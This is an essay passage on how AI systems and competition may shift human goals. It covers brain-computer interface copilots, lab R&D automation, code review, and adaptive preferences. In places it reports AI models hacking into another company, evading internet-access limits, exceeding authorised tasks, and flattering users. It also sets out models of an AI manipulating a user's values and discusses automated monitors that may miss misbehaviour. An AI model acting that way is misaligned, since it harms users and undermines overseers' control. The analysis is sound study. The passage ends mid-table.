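Engineers at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) have built a brain-computer interface in which AI supplies part of the movement. UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) explains that the user wears a cap of electrodes, which avoids surgery but gives a less reliable signal than an implant. A neural network picks out the features of this signal that reflect an intended movement. A Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking something through noisy readings, then combines each new estimate with a prediction based on earlier ones. A separate AI, the copilot, infers the user's target from the decoded movement and camera images, then helps move the cursor or robotic arm there.

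In a study published by *Nature Machine Intelligence* in September 2025, three people without a movement disability and one man paralysed from the waist down tested the system. In one task, they had to move a cursor to eight targets and hold it on each for at least half a second. With the copilot, the three hit targets 2.1 times as fast as without it, and the paralysed man 3.9 times as fast, according to *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a review of the field. In the other task, participants moved four blocks with the robotic arm. The paralysed man could not finish this task without the copilot, but with it he finished in about six and a half minutes and had a 93% success rate.

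Eduardo Fernández, a bioengineer who was not involved, praised the results in Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* (2025), but noted that they came from a single patient and that the tasks did not resemble daily life. He also said that the copilot helps without taking control away from the user. The experiment tested that claim only weakly, because the researchers had assigned the targets, so any steering towards them counted as help. At home, people choose their own goals, and some of those will be unusual.

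A small calculation, which does not describe UCLA's software, shows how an inferred goal can replace an intended one. A woman uses a robotic arm to reach for her cup nine times in ten and for her tablets once in ten. Her brain signal, read alone, indicates the right object 80% of the time. Today she wants the tablets, and the signal says so. Software that also takes her habits into account will put the probability that she wants the tablets at

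(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.08/0.26 ≈ 0.31.

The cup is still the better bet, so the arm brings her the cup. Over 100 reaches, the two methods would do as follows.

| What the arm follows | Cup, when she wants it | Tablets, when she wants them | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her signal alone | 72 of 90 | 8 of 10 | 80 |
| Her signal and her habits | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 90 |

The software has improved her average but prevents her from getting her tablets. If it also learned from its own deliveries, its data would indicate that she never wanted them, much as Glickman and Sharot's program turned a slight bias into a strong one. Speech implants have a similar problem because they use language models to fill in likely words, which may turn an unusual remark into a common one.

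The design can be fixed. If the arm waits for a second reading, and the errors in the two readings are independent, two signals for the tablets put the probability that she wants them at 0.64, and the arm gives them to her. The arm could also ask before acting on a doubtful guess. A user who can insist or say no keeps control in Fernández's sense.

Developers may have little incentive to add such a pause if buyers compare devices by speed and average success. *A Comprehensive Review of Endogenous EEG-Based BCIs for Dynamic Device Control* describes a trade-off between the user's autonomy and the actions a device takes based on its own sensors. *Brain-Computer Interfaces (BCIs) for daily activities*, a 2026 editorial, reports a broad shift towards machines that help proactively, and stresses that this can reduce users' workload without reducing their accuracy. But *Semi-Autonomous Robotic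 Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface* cites earlier work in which users wanted more control even though a more autonomous system performed better. If insurers paid only for the devices with the best scores, those users might not get the kind they preferred. Devices would then keep bringing the cup because doing so raised their scores, and correcting one device would not stop the others.

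### Changing a mood without writing a belief

In *Aren't you worried about mind control?*, the neural engineer Kozai (2026) explains why present brain implants cannot write beliefs or values directly into someone's head. He compares the brain to a building in which one office sends another a request and gets an answer. Electrical stimulation is like putting a charge on the wires in the walls. Lights flicker in every office, but nobody learns who sent the message or what it meant.

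The results support his view. When researchers stimulate the part of the brain that handles touch in the hand, one electrode may produce a buzz, another a tapping and another a feeling of cold. When they stimulate the visual areas, people see separate spots of light that don't form a picture. A belief such as "short shifts are good for residents" would be far harder to produce, because it depends on connections among many cells, and nobody knows which connections would have to change in a particular person.

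This is a strong reason to doubt that a device could write a specific belief into a brain, but a weaker reason to doubt that it could change what someone wants, because moods and urges may shift without a precise signal. The best evidence for this comes from deep brain stimulation, in which a surgeon places electrodes in the brain and a battery-powered device sends regular pulses through them. Doctors have used it for decades, mainly to treat the tremor and stiffness of Parkinson's disease.

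For *Neurosurgery in Parkinson disease* (2006), Schüpbach and colleagues interviewed 29 Parkinson's patients before and after surgery for deep brain stimulation (DBS). The patients moved much better afterward, but about two thirds said they felt strange or unfamiliar to themselves. In *Deflating the "DBS causes personality changes" bubble* (2018), Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen replied that ethicists had based a large debate on a few first-hand studies and striking cases. Parkinson's and the drugs for it can also change personality, and doctors often reduce those drugs after surgery. A patient may also struggle because her family had organised its life around her illness. Comparing the same people before and after surgery can't separate these causes.

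Switching the device off and on gives better evidence in individual cases. Mantione, Figee and Denys (2014) described a man who had stimulation for obsessive-compulsive disorder and developed a passion for the singer Johnny Cash. When the battery ran down, he went back to his old favourites. Albert Leentjens and colleagues reported a more serious case in a Dutch medical journal in 2004. Stimulation let a man with severe Parkinson's move, but it made him manic and reckless with money. Without it he was calm but bedridden. His doctors switched it off, judged him able to decide, and asked what he wanted. He chose to have it on and live in a psychiatric hospital.

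These cases suggest that stimulation can, at least occasionally, alter what a person wants while it is running. They do not show that this is common, and stimulation does not always leave patients feeling estranged from themselves. *Becoming more oneself?* (De Haan and colleagues, 2017) reports interviews with 18 people who had received stimulation for obsessive-compulsive disorder, some of whom felt that it had given them back the person they were before the illness. Evidence that stimulation altered a desire also does not show that the new desire is worse than the original.

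Software now makes some of the adjustments to brain stimulation. In 2025, American regulators approved a Medtronic system that raises or lowers stimulation in response to brain rhythms linked to Parkinson's symptoms. Those rhythms are a proxy for how well a patient moves, and they may reveal little about whether she is becoming impulsive. Nobody has shown that such a system has changed a patient's goals to get a better reading. But a system could in principle do this without being able to write beliefs into the brain, so doctors should ask families about changes in behaviour as well as check the signal.

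### Competition among augmented people

Phoenix expects pressure from colleagues to lead people to adopt implants. "Someone you work with will get it first," he told his audience. He predicted that everyone else would hold out for a while and then give in, as they did with smartphones. The philosopher Susan Schneider calls the idea that people must merge with AI to survive "very twisted", and wants developers to make AI that protects privacy and promotes flourishing instead. Phoenix may be right about the pressure, but it is a poor reason to get an implant. If everyone in an office has surgery just to keep up with the others, they are in the trap Alexander described.

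Pressure of this kind could also affect which desires people keep. Suppose a headset helped care-home managers concentrate but also dulled their distress at a resident's loneliness. A manager would finish her rotas faster and argue with head office less. Head office, seeing only the output, would buy one for every home. The company would then lose some of the reluctance that used to slow down harmful cuts, even though the headset contains no opinion about residents and each manager may be glad to feel less tired. No such headset exists, and a better one might make managers more attentive to residents. The selection model described earlier would favour whichever version raised the measured results, unless somebody penalized the harm.

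Torres (2026), in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, argues that the billionaires who promote merging will never let most people join them. If so, a successful merge might preserve the goals of a few humans and leave everyone else to compete with them. Prices could fall, as they did for phones, but an implant needs surgery and years of support from its maker, so even a cheap device might leave the user dependent on that company. Gordon and Seth (2024), in *Ethical considerations for the use of brain–computer interfaces for cognitive enhancement*, also discuss inequality and autonomy among the problems that enhancement implants would raise.

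Armies have considered enhancement for the same competitive reasons. *Cyborg Soldier 2050*, a 2019 study for the US Department of Defense, judged that better eyesight and hearing, artificial control of muscles and a direct link between brain and computer could be feasible by 2050. It predicted that civilian demand would drive much of the development. In 2021, British and German defence planners published *Human Augmentation*, which describes the person as a "platform" to improve, like a vehicle or an aircraft. They suggested that national interest, rather than ethical argument, might eventually decide whether countries use the technology. Both documents explore possible futures and do not announce programmes. Soldiers under orders are in a weak position to refuse an implant, and one that affected fear or hesitation could remove some of the doubt that makes an officer check a target again.

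The most extreme version of the merge removes the body. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson considers what might happen if engineers could scan human brains and run them as software. He calls these simulated brains emulations, or ems. Employers could copy a good worker as easily as a file. Hanson expects that most ems would be copied from a few hundred exceptionally productive people, and that ems' wages would fall towards the cost of running the computers. Most ems would work for much of their waking lives.

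Selection could change a workforce's goals without changing any individual's values. For example, engineers might scan the brains of two equally skilled accountants, one who is happy to work twelve hours a day and one who insists on evenings with her friends. If employers ordered 999 copies of the first and one of the second, 99.9% of the resulting workforce would prefer long hours. Its goals would all come from humans, but they would be a narrow selection of human goals.

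Hanson is less pessimistic about this than Bostrom was about minds assembled from hired modules. He thinks ems would still love, joke and find meaning in their work, as people in many hard-working societies have. All of it is speculative, because nobody has emulated a human brain, and ordinary AI may take over the work long before anyone can.

### Could enhanced people keep AI on course?

Supporters of brain interfaces have a better argument than the analogy with cells. Pugnet says AI is improving quickly while people still direct it with keyboards and screens, so their ability to understand and govern it falls behind. He hopes interfaces will carry more information between people and AI, and let AI learn what people intend from their brains instead of guessing from what they write. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* also doubts that people can keep their grasp on the world without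 some fusion with machines. An inspector with a better memory and quicker understanding might catch an error in a targeting list or a rota that her unaided colleague would miss.

Brain-computer interfaces already give people with paralysis more control over their lives. Bradford Smith, the first person with ALS to use Neuralink's implant, said it had given him "freedom, hope, and faster communication". When a device lets someone object, ask a question or choose her own supper, the people and software around her are more likely to serve her goals.

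It is less clear that a faster connection would help a healthy person supervise AI. Zheng and Meister (2025), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human thought and action handle only about 10 bits of information a second. An expert typist manages roughly ten keystrokes a second, and each adds about one bit because English is predictable. Other skilled tasks give similar figures. If the limit is in thinking rather than in the fingers, an implant that bypassed the fingers would add little speed. An interface could still help by improving thinking, but nobody has yet shown how to do that more than slightly.

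Learning intentions from the brain raises a different problem, because people want conflicting things. A smoker who is trying to quit has both a craving and a decision not to smoke, and the craving may produce the stronger signal. Altman wrote in 2017 that he had become "extremely addicted to the internet" and found it very hard to resist what the algorithms steered him towards. Software with direct access to his cravings could have served them even better. A brain signal might reflect what he wanted more accurately than a click, but the AI would still need to know which of his wishes he would stand by.

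An inspector who used a brain implant to help her check an AI would also have to trust the implant. If the AI's maker also supplied the implant, one fault could affect both the AI and her judgement of it.

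## Do the companies that build AI show the same drift?

AI developers make a good test case for divergence because they have publicly stated their goals. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all say they are building AI to benefit humanity. They also compete hard for customers, investors and staff, and they now use the models they sell for much of their own work. If competition and AI can together make an organisation diverge from the goals its people state, these companies should be among the first to show it.

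### How much of the work do models do?

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's June 2026 report, *When AI builds itself*. According to the report, Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines of code added to the company's main codebase in May, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

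Lines of code are a poor measure of who makes the decisions. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index that grades research and development tasks from 0 (no AI) to 5 (AI working alone). At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, it "leads", meaning it completes most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and that over 90% of the work was at level 3 or above. None of it reached level 5.

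People still choose the problems, and they seem to be better than the models at some of the judgement involved. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone off course and asked its models to suggest a next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how each session turned out, rated the best model's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64% of the time. In another 127 moments, when the researcher had made a good choice, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time.

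Anthropic produced all these figures about itself, with a lot of help from Claude. For example, a Claude-based agent catalogued the 15,000 tasks behind the index, according to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i dati*. If Claude tends to overrate or underrate its own part in the work, the index will be skewed in the same direction. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* warns that evidence on this subject depends almost entirely on patchy information that companies choose to release.

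METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, conducted an outside review between August and October and concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to AI, with great uncertainty. Staff using the newest internal model guessed that it made them up to 12 times as fast, which METR treated as very weak evidence. METR also found that researchers still used AI mainly as an assistant.

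Outsiders can't check most of this reasoning. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

### Why human checks become expensive

Suppose a programmer takes eight days to write and test a change to a program, and a colleague takes two days to review it. An AI that writes and tests eight times as fast cuts the total from ten days to three. Halving the review time would have saved 10% of the original schedule, but it would save a third of the new one, so a company in a hurry has a much stronger reason to cut review. Anthropic reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck.

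The best evidence of what can happen next comes from a software company that does not develop frontier AI. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied the company in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*. In June 2025, the company's technology chief told engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. He measured output in pull requests, which are proposed software changes that colleagues normally check. The engineers reached the target in the tenth month.

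| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per developer per month | 21 | 44 |
| Share that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share that a person reviewed with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The firm's pull requests roughly tripled, so people reviewed more of them than before. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were about 310 at the end. People reviewed roughly 211 of those, up from 89, but the number that nobody reviewed also rose, from 11 to about 99.

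This may have been a sensible trade-off. Engineers did not have to reverse a larger share of changes, so there was no sudden drop in quality. But as He and colleagues point out, that measure misses slower damage, such as code that is hard to maintain. The firm's target also counted the extra output but not the loss of human review, which is the usual weakness of a proxy.

The same shift seems to be happening elsewhere. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites research that found that many AI-written pull requests get no review, and that AI does a substantial part of the reviewing for the rest.

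At Anthropic, Claude now reviews proposed code changes, and the company estimates that these reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. Around 30,000 AI agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August, and an automated monitor checked every action before it took effect. The monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 20,000 that month. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review and sent about 50 of them to people, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*.

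People therefore saw about one flagged transcript in 2,000. Nobody could read 100,000 transcripts a week, and this level of review could be enough if the automated checks are good. But the low blocking rate could mean that agents rarely misbehave or that the monitor often misses misbehavior. Anthropic could find out which by planting harmful actions and counting how many the monitor catches.

### Commitments that gave way

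In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, which helped to weaken the signal that kept flattery in check. The update did well in standard tests, and a small trial suggested that users liked it. OpenAI released it even though some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off.

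OpenAI started to withdraw the update three days later, and said that in future it would let such doubts block a launch even if the numbers looked good. Nobody had set out to build a model that flattered users, so a measure of popularity had pulled the product away from what its makers wanted. But they noticed and reversed it within days, after a public outcry. If the pull were lasting, the flattery would return each time they removed it. A hint of this came in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 and so many users objected that it restored the older model for paying customers. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT the following February.

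In February 2026, Anthropic deliberately dropped its 2023 promise to pause training if its models became too capable for its safety measures. Under the rewritten policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping training while competitors carried on would not help anyone.

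Anthropic set out a fuller version of this argument in June, saying that a company that pauses alone gives up the lead, possibly to a less careful one. It said it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers did the same and everyone could verify it.

Anthropic's argument may well be correct, and a company that believes this argument should not promise to pause alone. But a promise that lapses whenever a rival is close protects the public only when competition is weak. If the argument is right, Anthropic is in the trap Alexander described.

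### Decisions to stop

Both companies also stopped profitable work in 2026. OpenAI paused some of its training after discovering that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. In September, OpenAI halted more training after an agent got round limits on its internet access. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model did not reliably stay within its authorised tasks in internal tests, according to *The Wall Street Journal*. Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments (the simulated settings in which models practise tasks) for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

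Some of the pressure to stop came from inside the companies. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, accusing AI companies of "gambling with our lives", and AI company employees called for restraint in a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, urged the whole industry to slow down in an essay published on 12 September. Anthropic had also kept its limits on military use when the Pentagon punished it for them.

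The pauses show that people could still interrupt the work. They are weaker evidence that people could overrule commercial pressure, because there were also commercial reasons to stop. An AI agent that breaks into other companies' computers can lead to lawsuits and frighten customers, so even a developer that cared only about profit would want to fix it.

The pauses also did not last. In November, OpenAI published results for GPT-6.2 and a stronger, unreleased model, according to Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Anthropic's pace in October was still about double the earlier rate. This does not show that Amodei was insincere. METR was measuring a speed-up that began a year earlier, and its assessment ended less than seven weeks after his essay. He had also asked for a joint slowdown, and no agreement on one had taken effect.

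Decisions about secrecy are just as hard to interpret. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the company removed evidence from METR's report because the evidence was commercially sensitive and because it might show rivals how to go faster. Either reason would justify the same redactions, so outsiders cannot tell how much each one mattered. METR also judged that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

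By contrast, OpenAI used *Perplexity and Intelligence* to publish a formerly secret measure of how well its models predict text. It accepted that this would help competitors judge its progress, but thought that shared safety standards mattered more. Publishing the measure does put OpenAI at a disadvantage, though probably a small one, since the measure shows how far its models have improved without explaining how to copy them.

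### Competition, the hybrid or human choice?

Ordinary competition explains the weakened commitments better than any effect of sharing work with AI. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter users. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and openly cited its rivals as a reason. At that time, Claude led less than 1% of the work, according to Anthropic's own index.

AI may still have added to the pressure indirectly. If AI doubles a rival's pace, a three-month pause lets that rival gain as much ground as a six-month pause did before. The leaders would then be responding to competition that their own models had intensified. This would also make joint agreements more valuable, because each company would lose more by stopping alone.

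Better internal company records could separate the two causes. An investigator could adapt He and colleagues' method, which aligns developers' records by the date each person started using AI, and align research teams' records by the date each team began letting AI lead its work. If teams start skipping reviews or granting more safety exceptions after that date, while similar teams do not, the way they share work with AI is probably responsible. If every team cuts corners in the weeks after a rival launches a new model, competition is the better explanation.

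A verified slowdown across the industry would be an even better test. If companies slowed down once their rivals did, competition had been driving them. But if a company's leaders ordered a slowdown and the pace hardly changed, the company would be pursuing speed against their wishes, even though its rivals had slowed down. This could happen if AI agents kept finding more efficient experiments and busy supervisors kept approving them. No developer has reported such a case.

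To show that people can overrule commercial pressure, a company would have to stop something profitable when no victim, customer or regulator was forcing it to. Anthropic may soon face such a choice. Its current policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in AI research. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. McCandlish has promised a report on where the company stands against its policy. If Anthropic agrees with Cotra and delays a model to put stronger safeguards in place, just after raising a record sum from investors, that would be good evidence that its people are still in charge. If it moves the threshold instead, outsiders should ask whether it gave the technical reasons for the change before keeping to the threshold would have cost it money.

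## When is a change in values a loss?

A company that relaxes one of its rules may have learned that the rule was a mistake, or it may have got used to whatever made money, and its staff could be sincere either way. The same doubt arises whenever people's values change while they work with AI. Suppose the care-home company has used short shifts for two years. Residents now say they like seeing a new face each morning, and managers think long conversations were never part of the job. If surveyed, everyone would say they were content.

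Members' approval of a hybrid would be weak evidence that nothing had gone wrong. A hybrid that can change what its members want can satisfy them either by meeting their existing wants or by changing those wants to match what it provides, and their approval afterwards looks the same in both cases.

### Sour grapes and vampires

The social theorist Jon Elster explored this problem in *Sour Grapes* (1983), using the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster called preferences formed this way adaptive preferences. If somebody then bars the fox from the grapes, he loses nothing under a theory that counts only satisfied wants, because he no longer wants them. But he thinks they are sour only because he cannot have them. Elster also pointed out that if people's wants could adapt without limit, any policy would satisfy them, so their satisfaction could not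 help anyone choose between policies.

Not every adaptation is a loss. A runner with a bad knee may take up swimming and come to love it. *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) argues that many such preferences are rational, and that we can distinguish them from the others by asking how the person herself appraises them. The fox would probably fail this test, because his view of the grapes depends on his not noticing how he came to hold it. A resident who enjoys new faces might pass, while one who gave up hoping for a friend among the carers might not.

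The philosopher Martha Nussbaum goes further in *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001), arguing that some existing preferences are a bad basis for social policy. She visited women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, in India, who were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water. Before a government awareness programme arrived, they apparently felt no anger about this and did not consider their conditions unhealthy. Afterwards they protested to the local government, asking for clean water, electricity and a health visitor. The programme might have looked like a failure in a satisfaction survey, because it made the women much more discontented. Nussbaum considers the result an improvement, and notes that the women were happy with the changes and would not choose to go back.

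Their values may never have changed. They may always have preferred clean water but not known they could demand it. To distinguish a change in values from a lack of information, an investigator would have to give people the missing information and then see whether their preferences changed.

Comparing before and after is harder when nobody can know beforehand what the new life is like. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches people something they could not have learned without it and changes what they care about most. In *The Transformative Experience*, she imagines that you have a single chance to become a humane vampire, who drinks only the blood of farmed animals. All your friends and relatives have done it, and they tell you it is fabulous. They are sincere, but they are judging by the values they have as vampires, and you would do the same if you became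 one.

Other philosophers doubt that the future is so hard to see. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes Elizabeth Harman's argument that someone who has looked after a much younger sibling has some idea of what parenthood is like. Paul replies that for such a person, becoming a parent may not be transformative. The entry also discusses love, which changes people through a long series of small steps. Smiling at a stranger or having coffee with them transforms nobody, but after thirty years together both people may be very different. Working with AI is more like this than like the vampire's choice, because a manager who approves a rota every week is never asked whether she wants to become someone else.

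### Whose values should an assistant serve?

Developers usually train AI as if each person's preferences were fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop this assumption. In their model, a person can be in one of several cognitive states and scores the same events differently in each. The AI's actions can move the person between states. Someone has to decide which state's scores count before anyone can work out the AI's best action.

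In one example, Bob has an AI that can show him conspiracy theories. By his initial values, the first exposure is worth −100, but it makes him a believer, and he then values each further exposure at +100. If the AI tries to maximise the total value, counting each exposure by Bob's values at the time, it breaks even after two exposures and gains from the third onwards. It will therefore convert him, even though he would have hated the idea beforehand.

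In a two-year example from the care-home company, which schedule is better depends on which values we use to judge it. A manager believes that residents need unhurried mornings. Her assistant can draft long shifts for both years, which won't change her values, or short shifts for both years, which she will dislike at first but approve of by the second year. By her original values, long shifts are worth 5 points a year and short shifts 2. By the values she would develop under short shifts, long shifts are worth 3 points a year and short shifts 9.

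| Values used as the judge | Long shifts | Short shifts | The assistant drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her original values, both years | 5 + 5 = 10 | 2 + 2 = 4 | Long shifts |
| The values she holds each year | 5 + 5 = 10 | 2 + 9 = 11 | Short shifts |
| The values she ends up with, both years | 5 + 5 = 10 | 9 + 9 = 18 | Short shifts |

An assistant that serves a person's current values each year has a small incentive to change them, and one that serves her final values has a large incentive. Carroll and colleagues argue that common training methods resemble these two. Systems that learn from clicks as they happen are close to the first. Chatbots that learn from people's ratings of finished answers, such as the thumbs up from Claude's users, are closer to the second.

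The first row may not be the safe choice if we change the story and keep every number. Suppose the manager is new and thinks of residents as a list of tasks. The assistant can leave her as she is, or it can draft rotas with time for conversation, which she will find wasteful in the first year and understand in the second. The scores could be the same as before, with the tasks-only rota in place of long shifts, but serving her original values would now mean that she never learns to do the job well. Carroll and colleagues point out that in Bob's case, too, a different story with the same mathematics can make the AI's influence look desirable. A formula that uses only the scores therefore can't distinguish education from manipulation.

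Serving someone's original values can also make them miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, but who would hate the life once he had it. An AI that acted only on his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

Another approach is to judge by the values people would have developed without the AI. This allows for ordinary growth but treats it as good enough, so a tutor or therapist couldn't get credit for helping someone do better. Shortening the period over which the AI plans doesn't solve the problem either. If the manager's assistant looked only one year ahead, it would leave her alone, since 5 is more than 2. But clickbait attracts readers immediately and loses their trust later, so a system that plans only for the short term will choose it, while one that looks further ahead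 may not.

Carroll and colleagues' most cautious proposal is to allow only what every version of the person would consider at least as good as having no AI. If the first manager would have written long shifts by herself, this rule excludes the short ones, which score 4 by her original values instead of 10. The rule would permit software that took over some of her paperwork and raised the score of long shifts by a point under both sets of values. But it would stop the second manager from learning. In many of their examples, doing nothing is the only policy the rule allows.

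Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules and found that each one either permits influence that people would object to or is too cautious to be useful. Their cases are deliberately small, and they show that each rule can fail but not how often it would. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people help friends and children in acceptable ways without a theory of whose preferences count.

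### Four standards for judging a change

Perhaps the most natural test is whether the person agreed to the change beforehand. Laukkonen and colleagues rely on something like this test when they defend guidance that a user has authorised. Somebody who asks an AI to make her more patient has no reason to complain if it works. But her agreement means less if she could not have known what she was agreeing to, as in the vampire case. The test also gives a person's past self authority over a later self who may know more. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later asks it to order some. Refusing might protect her health or hold her to a plan she has good reasons to abandon.

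Informed reflection avoids some of this by using what the person would want if she knew the facts and had time to think as the standard. The most ambitious version is Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" (2004), in which a superintelligent AI would act on what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed. The standard works well for the fox but less well for the vampires, who could know all the facts, reflect for a century and still recommend the change. People who start with different values may also reflect equally carefully and still disagree, and somebody has to decide which conditions count as good reflection. Nussbaum argues that any procedure worth accepting will contain so many value judgements that it amounts to a list of goods.

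Nussbaum therefore starts with a list of goods, such as health, bodily safety and close relationships. On this view, a change in values is a loss if it leaves people worse off in these goods, whatever they now say about it. An objective list can identify the harm to a resident who no longer misses having friends, which the other standards may overlook. But the women in Andhra Pradesh had their own ideas of what was proper, and critics accuse reformers who override such ideas of brainwashing. Nussbaum's main defence is that governments should guarantee people the ability to have these goods and leave them free to decline them. She also rejects views that ignore what people want altogether. A list still offers little guidance when someone's values shift from one listed good to another, as when a manager starts to care more about her family and less about her residents.

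The fourth standard is whether people can still revise their values after the change. It is attractive for judging AI because nobody has to decide which values are best. But it doesn't handle commitment well. A couple who marry or have a child close off many other lives, and often want to. If every lost option counted as a harm, some of the best decisions people make would be losses.

### When following instructions isn't enough

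The strongest supporters of protecting people's ability to choose are critics of "intent alignment", the aim of building AI that does what people intend. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that this aim is insufficient because AI can shape the intentions it follows. They use "agency" to mean people's power to choose their own goals and act on them. An assistant could carry out every instruction truthfully while the range of things its user might ask for shrank, and the user could feel fully in control throughout.

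They simulated a person choosing among four options with the same long-run reward. The value of each option drifted at random, and an AI nudged the value of the option it recommended by 1/200 as much as the random changes. Within 10,000 steps, the simulated person chose one option almost every time. The total reward was much higher than without the AI, so anyone who measured only reward would have called this a success. Giving the AI a fixed record of the person's original values produced similar results.

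Part of the explanation is that random changes mostly cancel out while steady nudges add up. Over 10,000 steps, random changes of size 1 typically leave an option about 100 away from where it started. The same number of nudges of size 1/200, all in one direction, move it by 50.

The simulation shows that a tiny, consistent influence can narrow what a simple learner does. It does not establish Mitelut and colleagues' much stronger claim that AI which follows human intent will converge on removing human agency. It also leaves out boredom, arguments with friends and job changes, which might counteract the narrowing in real people. The simulated person lost no reward by giving up three options, so whether she lost anything depends on whether options matter for their own sake.

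In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Mitelut and colleagues propose giving the AI a separate penalty for actions that remove goals a person could otherwise have chosen. A commenter on a summary of the paper objected that people already value having good options, so an AI that had really learned human values would protect them without a special rule. A co-author replied that agency needs priority because an AI weighing many values at once would sacrifice it. That worry is reasonable, since goods that a measure leaves out or underweights tend to be lost. One difficulty with the proposal is that Mitelut and colleagues think AI systems rather than people must increasingly judge whether human agency is safe, which would hand over one of the most important decisions people make.

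### The case against freezing values

Protecting today's values from AI could also be a serious mistake. Transhumanists, who want people to use technology to extend their abilities, often argue that the best ways of living may be ones that present-day minds cannot appreciate. Bostrom has compared our position to that of chimpanzees, who cannot understand what it is like to be human. Hanson has argued that much of the fear of AI is a fear of the future, since values have changed enormously over the centuries and would keep changing without AI.

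Carroll and colleagues call it "lock-in" when an AI keeps people as they were on the day it learned their preferences. If a user, Bob, already believed conspiracy theories on that day, an AI that served his original values would keep feeding them to him and would draw him back if he started to doubt them. Retraining the AI might not help, because Bob would ask for more of the same. Similarly, a society that had locked in its values in 1700 would have kept slavery.

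Most readers will agree that abolition was progress, but they are judging it by the values it produced. How it happened is better evidence. Enslaved people resisted, opponents of slavery argued in public, and many slaveholders' descendants came to reject slavery after hearing both sides. A change in values that happens because it makes people easier to satisfy has no such history. So the fact that values inevitably change is a poor reason to accept whichever change a company's software happens to cause.

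### What most positions share

All these views give reasons to want people to be able to find out how their values changed and to have a real chance of changing them back. Consent given beforehand counts for more if people can later reverse the change. People need accurate information to reflect well, including information about what influenced their reflection. Choice and practical reasoning are central to Nussbaum's list, and those who hope for better values in future need people to remain able to reconsider their present ones. Some worthwhile changes, such as having a child, cannot be undone, so failing this condition is a warning rather than proof of a loss. The warning is much more serious when nobody chose the change.

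The condition is also specific enough to check. If the company had recorded how its managers ranked several rotas before they used the software, it could show each manager her old answers, explain what the software had been recommending, and let her run long shifts without it for a few months. If she returns to her original ranking, her contentment depended on having forgotten the alternative. If she still prefers short shifts after trying both, most of these standards would accept her new view, although Nussbaum might ask what had happened to the residents. If nobody at the company remembers how to staff a long shift, it can no longer run the trial, and the managers have lost the ability to reconsider, whichever rota is better.

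## What would count as evidence that a hybrid's goals have diverged?

Suppose the care-home company refuses to let its managers try long shifts again. An outsider who suspects divergence would have to rely on staff records, surveys and what the company does under pressure. The surveys might show that residents have become lonelier since the software arrived. That would justify an investigation, but loneliness can rise for many reasons, most of which do not involve a change of goal.

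| Explanation | What an investigator would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Misuse | The harm stops when the person responsible leaves |
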